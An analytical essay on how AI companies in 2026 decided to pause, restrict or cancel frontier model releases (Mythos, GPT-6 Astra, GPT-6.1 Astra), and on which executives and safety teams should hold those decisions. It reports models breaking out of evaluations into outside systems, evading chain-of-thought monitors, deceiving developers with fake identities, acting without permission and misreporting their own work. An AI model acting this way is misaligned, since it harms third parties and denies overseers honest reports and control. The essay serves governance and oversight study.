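In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos as Anthropic's most capable model for cyber work. The same skill can help a bank find holes in its software or help a criminal exploit them, so it mattered a great deal who had access.

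Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research and labs, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic's policy gave the final decision on dangerous models to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), both in the version replaced in February 2026 and in the one that took effect in July, so they are the most likely people to have approved the April restriction. Penn's remark is about a later launch and does not show who proposed or approved the first one. The restriction cost Anthropic the money that excluded customers would have paid, an amount that is hard to estimate from outside.

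Axios noted that two months before restricting Mythos, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. So Anthropic was willing to limit a model even without that rule. But if it judges the next such model safe enough to release to everyone, outsiders who disagree may not be able to point to a broken promise.

### The pauses of summer 2026

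OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each found in 2026 that models under test had got into other organisations' computers without permission.

OpenAI's staff initially decided to keep a cyber evaluation running. On 27 June, people responding to suspicious activity by the company's agents traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. The details about the evaluations and the server crash come from OpenAI's own disclosures, collected in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 corporate restructuring.

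The advice given on 27 June may have mattered more than any decision OpenAI's executives made that summer. The people who gave it were not deciding on a launch, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they thought they were making a decision for the chief executive or the board. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

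Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work task by task to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It does not give a dollar figure or name who ordered the pauses.

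According to the same post, the new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, work stops unless the teams can justify continuing, so whoever is on duty when an ambiguous alert arrives no longer has to prove a danger to interrupt an expensive run. But one of the three teams is the research team, which wants its experiment to finish, and OpenAI did not explain what happens if the teams disagree. The rule also doesn't help if the monitoring system misses the behaviour.

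Anthropic also halted certain evaluations and paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, according to its post of 31 August 2026. Restarting a risky environment could reasonably count as a development decision that needs the RSO's approval, but the policy does not show who ordered the pauses. A security engineer could have switched off an environment within minutes, before the RSO knew about it.

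### Astra, from the first warning to release

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented of the 2026 cases. OpenAI put the model on sale about four weeks after warning that it might be too dangerous for the company's existing security.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements |
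| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

The concern came from expert assessments and OpenAI's internal tests, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion one evening and published it the next day.

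Later tests strengthened the case. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on that test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise with experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a single file.

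By 1 September OpenAI also had evidence in favour of release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. It had also recreated conditions like those of the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its task was too hard. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

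One finding counted against Astra's release. OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes out while it works, and relied on this monitoring as a second layer of protection if the model misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI thought the risk acceptable because these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Someone else could have judged the risk differently, since a model's good behaviour the rest of the time is only partly reassuring if the monitor exists to catch rare violations.

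OpenAI did not disclose who weighed them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and the chief executive or a designee should have approved the release. The company's posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September attribute the judgements to OpenAI and name no individual or group.

The restart of the large training run raises a similar problem. The framework requires OpenAI to halt a Critical model's development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI was also supposed to update the framework before any model reached that level but, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, had not done so. It therefore had to write the standard for Astra and judge whether it had met that standard within the same few weeks. The new controls may well have been good, but a company can more easily loosen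 a standard it writes while an expensive run is waiting than one it published the year before.

Some reports gave the decisive role to the board's committee, the SSC. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, stated that the SSC has the power to make the final decision on releasing new OpenAI models, including Astra. That doesn't establish that the committee used this power. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in its posts on the decision to release Astra. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, announced a new committee member and described the committee's work, but did not mention any decision on Astra.

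The SSC probably did review Astra. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He added that its requests for more information before a "final review" had delayed other models, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. This suggests the committee regularly looks at models before release, which the framework does not clearly require. But he testified months before Astra's launch, and it has not been disclosed whether the SSC approved Astra, attached conditions or simply raised no objection.

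The US government also examined the model. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House in August that it planned to delay the release, and Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days with a model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The government has not published the scheme's rules. Because taking part was voluntary, officials can't have had a formal veto, although a chief executive would probably find it difficult to launch a model after they had objected.

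The delay and the restrictions cost OpenAI some business. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber features, even though OpenAI regards selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also expected its extra checks to interrupt some customers' legitimate work. It did not publish an estimate of the lost sales.

Astra's safety remained in dispute after its release. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relayed these findings and noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Even so,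 the results conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-aligned model. Both sets of results may be accurate, since the two organisations used different tests, but the decision to release the model relied heavily on OpenAI's own results.

### Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Researchers at the company had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

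GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and completed more long tasks without help, but it more often gave users false accounts of what it had and had not done. Sometimes it started work without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These faults are worse in combination. If an assistant deletes the wrong files and admits it, the owner can usually recover them, but if it reports that it only tidied the folder, the owner may not look for the missing files until the backup has expired.

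Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision as a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to stay within the limits of its task without giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. According to Jain's statement, as quoted by ITPro, the new version was less "lazy" but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what it had done.

Jain gave the reasons for the delay, but the available accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI, so the decision-maker is undisclosed here as well. The chief executive could have made the decision or designated Jain to make it, and the SSC could also have asked for the delay.

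OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time for sales, the day before its annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson. OpenAI kept part of its investment, because it intends to use the same base model for further training and for later GPT-6 models. It did not say whether it would keep testing Astra internally, ITPro reported. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models that month did not cover Astra, according to InfoCity, so the decision not to release it was separate.

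Some people suspect that when a company announces that a model is too dangerous to sell, it is advertising how powerful its models are. Jackson concedes that talk of danger has helped AI companies seem important, but points out that many of their staff sincerely believe in the dangers and that investors had lately been reacting badly to such news. The faults OpenAI described also make poor advertising, because a model that misreports its own work sounds unreliable to business customers.

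Jackson objects that OpenAI was free to decide alone. He thinks it made the right decision, but he considers it negligent to depend on a private company to do so each time, because every developer gains from having the best model on the market and a competitor may be less careful. He would prefer governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would deal with the pressure to sell, provided that the officials had testers as good as the company's own researchers, who found the faults in this case.

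### What the cases can show

Outsiders see only the cases that companies disclose, willingly or not. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned of the two formal delays six months later because he had to testify in a lawsuit, and it still doesn't know which models were delayed or why. Launches that went ahead over staff objections are probably even less visible, because a company has little reason to announce that it overruled its safety team and nothing went wrong.

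OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alone can't explain the company's more cautious decisions in 2026. The same version was in force when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, when its staff let the cyber evaluation continue in June, when it delayed Astra and when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Any of several other changes could also explain the caution. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and deception was one of the faults it found in GPT-6.1 Astra. In October 2025, as part of the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured written commitments about the SSC's power to halt releases. The company had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in, and regulators, customers and journalists were watching it closely, though that scrutiny would probably fade after a quiet year.

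The form of the evidence may also have mattered. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had only an impression to set against favourable numbers, and they lost the argument. The researchers who doubted GPT-6.1 Astra had test results showing that it was worse than the model it would replace. Two cases 17 months apart are weak support for any general rule, but they suggest that a safety team gains influence when it can back its suspicions with measurements before the launch date.

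A better test of a company's structure would be a profitable launch, with no recent scandal, where the safety staff recommend waiting, the chief executive wants to proceed, and the company later publishes who prevailed. Kolter's two delays might be such cases, but he testified that the SSC had met no resistance when it used its authority, so management may equally have been happy to accept them.

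## What should the chief executive decide, and what should the technology chief?

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons for involving the chief executive in the final decision about a dangerous model, but the chief executive has more reasons than most employees to want a launch. A company can leave the decision with the chief executive and make somebody else answerable for the technical facts behind it. The technology chief, who may be called the chief technology officer or chief scientist, is the natural person for that job.

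### The case for the chief executive

Delaying a model until a safeguard is ready affects almost every part of an AI company. Somebody has to move engineers onto the safeguard, find another use for idle computing power, explain the delay to customers and accept lower revenue that quarter. The chief executive can take engineers from the product team, which the head of safety can't do, and can cancel a training run, which the head of product can't do.

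Anthropic relied on this kind of authority when it postponed a training run for six weeks in November 2026. It used the time to move technical employees to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News. A safety team with a veto might have stopped the run, but it couldn't have reassigned the staff or provided the computing systems that made the delay useful.

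A single named decision-maker also can't pass the blame. Suppose a committee of eight approves a model that then helps a gang shut down a hospital's computers. The product head says she trusted the safety tests, the head of safety says he asked for more, and the lawyer says she only reviewed the contracts. All three might be telling the truth. A chief executive who signed the approval has no such excuse, and so has a reason to ask harder questions before signing. But this works only if the directors or the public know who signed and can hold that person to account.

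The chief executive can also consider benefits that fall outside every other manager's job. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a delay that loses a month's sales may help with hiring and make rivals more careful. However, this is his own account, and he thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, which gives him a reason to stay ahead.

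### The case against

A chief executive who thinks careful companies do the most good when they lead the field can see a delay as bad for safety as well as revenue. Anthropic said in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list relayed by thezvi. A careful company may lose influence if it falls far behind, but a chief executive can make this argument before every launch and usually benefits if it succeeds.

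Shares are part of the benefit. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a founder who owned 1% of a company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November 2026, would still have $2.6 billion after giving away 80%. A board can avoid adding to the pressure by not tying bonuses to launch dates.

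Chief executives also make promises to investors. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. A chief executive who then keeps a powerful model from the research team slows the plan investors paid for. But Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, The Straits Times reported. Amodei can point to that warning if they complain about a delay.

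Anthropic has sometimes resisted these pressures. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that it would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, postponing a training run. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. But caution can also benefit a company. The announcement came as AI safety advocates were increasingly criticising Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and the share price did not suffer. The delay therefore reveals little about what Amodei would do if waiting were unpopular with everyone.

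A well-meaning chief executive may make a bad decision because managers soften bad news as they pass it up. Suppose a tester reports that a model broke into 6 of 20 practice networks. The team leader knows the networks were easier than real ones and calls the result "concerning but preliminary". A vice-president has room for one line about security on the chief executive's slides, and writes that work on safeguards is on track. Nobody has lied, but the chief executive approves the launch without hearing about the six networks.

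The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching in unusually cold weather because rubber seals might fail. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about this advice.

Companies can reduce the filtering by giving the chief executive the original results and any dissent along with the summary. Under its policy, Anthropic does part of this by sending internal comments with each Risk Report. But a chief executive can't recheck hundreds of pages of test results and still needs someone to vouch for them.

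The objections are good reasons to limit the chief executive's discretion, but they don't show that someone else would be a better final decision-maker. A technology chief or head of safety who took over the decision would soon face the same pressure from investors and would have less authority to move staff and money.

### What the technology chief should vouch for

The technology chief should vouch that the evidence about a model is sound and that the company can build a proposed safeguard within the expected time and cost.

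Whoever vouches for the evidence needs to know how the testers got it. If a model fails all 50 hacking tasks, it may be harmless, or the testers may have given it ten minutes for tasks that take two hours. It may also have recognised that it was being tested. The chief executive can't tell which of these is true from a score of zero.

The technology chief's job gets harder as models do more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that models able to automate AI research might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. So the technology chief needs to know which results came from a model and whether a person has checked them.

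If engineers promise a safeguard such as a filter in six weeks, the technology chief should be able to say how likely that is, what the filter will miss and whether extra staff would speed up the work. Sometimes nobody knows how to build the safeguard, and the technology chief should then tell the chief executive so instead of giving a date.

The technology chief shouldn't mix these findings with an opinion on whether the launch is worth the risk. A director who reads that a model is "safe enough to launch" can't tell whether the filter works well or the writer thinks a poor filter is acceptable. The chief executive should decide whether the risk is worth taking, because that depends on revenue, customers and the public as well as on engineering.

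Some of the controls should restrict the chief executive too. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers stop insiders, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, from getting around limits on use. A technology chief may therefore have to build a control that the chief executive can't switch off.

### The conflict with the capability roadmap

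The technology chief is often responsible for the capability roadmap, the plan for what the company's next models will be able to do and when. A finding that a model is dangerous then delays the technology chief's own project. This can influence even honest people when they decide whether an ambiguous result deserves another week of testing.

The Challenger case shows how the two jobs can conflict. After NASA questioned Thiokol's advice not to launch, the company's managers met privately. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection, and Thiokol recommended the launch. The engineers still opposed it, but Lund, whose job was to represent their judgement, had started weighing the customer's wishes as well.

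The people who build a model know where it is likely to be strong, and an outsider might vouch for tests without noticing gaps in them. That is a good reason to have the builders explain the evidence, but it doesn't justify making them its only judges. A company could ask the technology chief to vouch for the safeguard and require a second signature on the capability tests from someone with no responsibility for the roadmap. A small company without a second qualified person could use an outside evaluator.

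### Who has been Anthropic's RSO?

Anthropic gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to people who already had senior technical jobs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to appointing an RSO in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

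Kaplan is probably still the RSO, although version 3.4 of the policy does not name the holder. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, listed the "CSO" among those who could block big advances in capability, where the policy lists the RSO. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), a Mexican news article from 19 November, described Kaplan as chief science officer, responsible for research, model evaluation and reducing risk. Those responsibilities fit the RSO's duties but do not establish that he holds the post.

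Kaplan's other job creates the conflict described above. In November 2025 he set Anthropic's long-term research agenda and oversaw the development of its main models with other technical leaders, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If Kaplan, as RSO, finds that a model needs more safeguards, he may have to delay his own research plans.

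Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 shows how much can depend on the RSO's judgement. The company decided that the model did not need a comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. The RSO oversaw that decision, according to a 2025 comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Automated tests supported the conclusion, and it may well have been right. But if Kaplan was still the RSO, a leader of model development also oversaw how thoroughly the company assessed one of its models.

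A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong objected that the first policy had tied safeguards to the results of tests chosen in advance, while the 2024 version relied on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. That is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but it makes the choice of who decides more important.

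A co-founder may be better able than a hired compliance manager to refuse Amodei. Kaplan is one of the seven founders who together control most shareholder votes, and he understands the models. But he has worked closely with Amodei for years and shares his interest in the company's success. Anthropic could keep a co-founder as RSO and give someone else responsibility for the capability roadmap.

### The product head and the general counsel

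The product head should report what a delay would cost and which customers could safely have early access. The product head may recommend a launch but should not decide whether a safeguard is good enough.

The general counsel should explain what the law and the company's contracts require, including any duty to report a danger to the authorities. A lawful launch can still be reckless, so legal clearance should not count as safety approval. The general counsel represents the company rather than the chief executive, which matters if the chief executive asks for help keeping bad results from the board.

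### Personal responsibility in aviation and finance

US aviation rules put responsibility for safety on the person who controls the resources. The federal regulation 14 CFR Part 5 requires airlines to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. A 2024 amendment extended the requirement to many charter operators and aircraft manufacturers.

Each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and remains ultimately responsible for their safety. An airline therefore can't comply by naming a safety director who has no budget. The accountable executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews safety performance and must act if it is poor. The executive also appoints managers to monitor hazards and report back. The company must specify which levels of management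 may accept a safety risk.

It is hard to measure how much the rule has helped, because fatal US airline accidents were already rare when it took effect. Boeing's experience suggests that naming an accountable executive does not ensure that bad news reaches that person. The company had a safety management system before the rule required one, but in February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

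The UK's Senior Managers Regime spreads personal responsibility across several executives. It took effect for banks in March 2016 and later for most other financial firms. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, a regulator had to approve senior managers before they took up their posts, and each needed a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm broke a rule, the regulator could fine the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only after showing that the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

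Regulators have used the regime to fine people in both jobs. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's main technology supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. The move failed and locked customers out of their accounts. An AI company's technology chief could make Abarca's mistake by passing on a team's unchecked promise that a filter will work.

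The Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps enforce the regime, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, and about 95% said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers, and managers may respond to the threat of fines by collecting paperwork to protect themselves. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime.

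The aviation rule supports making the chief executive the final decision-maker, while the UK regime shows how the technology chief can be personally responsible for a separate part of the work. An AI company could adopt written statements of responsibility now, but it couldn't give itself an outside regulator with the power to fine the people who sign them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. In mid-February, testers find that it can break into well-defended networks without help, which crosses the company's cyber threshold. A filter that blocks requests for such attacks would be ready six weeks after the planned launch. The product head expects the delay to cost $40 million a week, or $240 million in total.

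The table sets out one way to assign the decision rights. It is a proposal, and no company has published exactly these rules.

| Task | Who does it | If all agree | If the chief executive and technology chief disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply facts | Testers, engineers, product head and general counsel | They report the test results, the state of the filter, the cost of waiting and any legal duties | The chief executive and the board receive the same unedited facts |
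| Vouch for the facts | Technology chief, with a second signature on the tests from outside model development | Both confirm the test results, and the technology chief confirms the six-week estimate | The technology chief writes down the disagreement, and the chief executive can't edit it |
| Recommend | Head of safety | Delay the public release, but give 50 vetted security firms access on 1 March | The recommendation goes to the board as well |
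| Decide | Chief executive | Accepts the recommendation and moves 12 engineers to the filter | Can order a delay at once, but can't launch until the board's safety committee has both accounts |
| Veto | A safety officer who does not own the roadmap | Has no need to use it | Can block the public release, whichever side the technology chief takes |
| Must be told | Board's safety committee, affected staff and customers | They hear about the delay before 1 March | The committee hears about the dispute within a day |

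Suppose the chief executive wants to launch on 1 March with an unfinished filter, and the technology chief says the filter misses one attack request in five. If the chief executive doubts that figure, their dispute is factual, and another team can repeat the test in a few days. If the chief executive accepts the figure but thinks the launch is worth the risk, more testing won't settle the disagreement. The chief executive should then have to state in writing that the company would launch with a filter that misses one attack request in five. The safety officer and the directors can respond to that statement before customers get the model.

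If instead the technology chief wants to launch and the chief executive wants to wait, the chief executive can simply delay the launch. The company can end an unnecessary delay the following week, but it can't undo an attack that criminals have already carried out with the model.

A technology chief who disagrees with the chief executive also needs a way to reach the board. In November 2025, Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, reported to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Observer. She is the chief executive's sister and, according to Anthropic's share-sale filing, chairs the board. If Patil still reports to her, he should be able to take a dispute directly to the two outside directors on the safety committee.

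## What powers does a safety team need to stop a release?

A safety team needs more than a veto to stop a release, because it must first find out whether the model is dangerous, and its members must be able to say so without losing their jobs. The team needs access to information, enough time and computing power to test the model, a required sign-off before launch, the power to halt work already under way, a route to the board that bypasses the chief executive, and protection for its members' jobs and pay.

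### What fails without each power

Robert Lewis was chief risk officer of AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in September 2008. An AIG subsidiary had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities, and the contracts could require AIG to hand over cash if the securities lost value. Lewis and other senior executives told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation, that they had not known about this term until customers began demanding the cash in July 2007. The power to veto the contracts would not have helped Lewis, because he didn't know they contained this term.

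Safety staff at an AI company can miss things if they see only the results that the research team chooses to send. They need direct access to the model, the training records and other teams' tests, and they need to know what the company has promised to do. In Obsolete's April 2025 newsletter article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee described information about the company's safety procedures as "very siloed". The employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

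Testing takes time and computing power because the worst behaviour may be rare. If a model tries to break out of its test environment in one run out of 500, testers who run it 100 times have only an 18% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance they need about 1,500 runs, and each run may occupy expensive chips for hours. A team without the time or computing power for that many runs will probably report that it found nothing, which a chief executive can mistake for a finding that the model is safe.

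*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions were not "very fair". Faster, automated tests could explain some of the reduction, but automation doesn't help much if experts need two weeks to interpret a strange result.

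If a release requires the safety team's sign-off, it has to wait when the team hasn't finished by launch day. Without that requirement, the launch goes ahead unless somebody more senior stops it, and management may not even ask for the team's opinion. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes an example at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations embarrassed Axon publicly, but the members could have had more influence if the company had needed their sign-off.

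The sign-off also has to cover the right models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That may have been correct, but whoever decides that a model falls outside the rules has in effect approved its release.

A veto over releases can't stop a run that has already started. It would not have helped when OpenAI's staff let a cyber evaluation continue in June 2026, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Somebody on duty needs the power to stop a run on suspicion, and needs to know that a mistaken stop won't end their career. The company can limit the disruption by keeping the halt short. For example, any member of the safety team might be able to stop a run for 24 hours, and only a senior manager could extend the halt.

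If the chief executive wants to go ahead with a release, the safety team needs to be able to reach the directors. Approaching them unofficially can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo criticising the company's security with some board members, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He later said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. Either way, a colleague who heard about the case might hesitate to write to a director. A company can make such contact routine by having the head of safety meet the board's committee every month without the chief executive present.

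A risk officer's veto will not hold in a serious disagreement with a chief executive who can reassign the officer. Madelyn Antoncic, chief risk officer of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, warned against taking on too much risk. Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators in 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and went bankrupt the following year.

The way staff are paid can also discourage them from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and that the clause embarrassed him, and the company dropped it. But even without such a clause, employees with most of their savings in company shares have a reason to stay quiet, since a public warning could reduce the shares' value.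 Paying safety staff more in cash and less in equity would weaken that incentive.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over four years.

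According to a Fortune report relayed by Obsolete, the team never received the computing power it was promised. Leike wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its chips over four years, but a four-year total is easy to postpone because management can always say that the team will get its share later. A monthly minimum would have shown within weeks whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

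Superalignment did long-term research and had no formal role in approving launches. A separate Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities, and its leadership changed repeatedly. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. About eight months later Candela left the post to become what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare.

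OpenAI then spread the preparedness work across several teams and made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for governing it. The chief executive can reject the group's recommendations. In April 2025 the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. OpenAI had named five technical leaders to its first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and by April 2025 only two of them were still in similar jobs.

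These people left for different reasons. Candela said he wanted to return to hands-on work, and rival companies were competing for experienced safety researchers. The turnover still made the job harder for their successors. A new head of preparedness has to learn which test results to distrust and which managers have ignored earlier warnings. Eight months is a short time to learn this and then win an argument with the chief executive.

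In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, and in February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, would take the job. Saachi Jain was head of safety systems by September, when she explained the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve renewable one-year terms, so Agarwal may no longer be its chair.

### Bank risk officers and medicines inspectors

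US law already gives some of the six powers to people in other industries. The rules for large banks are in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, part of the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY in the Code of Federal Regulations. As of July 2026, that part applied to groups with at least $100 billion in assets.

Each of these banks must appoint a chief risk officer with experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees how company-wide risk limits are set, monitors whether staff keep to them, and reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the board's risk committee. The officer must report directly to the committee and the chief executive. The bank must set the officer's pay and other incentives in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, so a bonus that rose with trading profits would be hard to justify.

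The risk committee must be independent and have no other function. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the previous three years or be an immediate relative of a recent executive officer. The committee must meet at least quarterly, review the risk officer's reports and keep full records, including of its decisions. A chief executive who kept the risk officer away from the committee would therefore break a federal rule.

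Regulation YY does not give the risk officer an express veto. Senior management must approve a new product before launch if it could significantly affect the bank's ability to meet its cash obligations. The rule also does not specify who may dismiss the officer. In 2015, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, recommended that dismissal require approval from the board or its risk committee and that the bank disclose it publicly. Those conditions would have made it harder for Lehman to reassign Antoncic.

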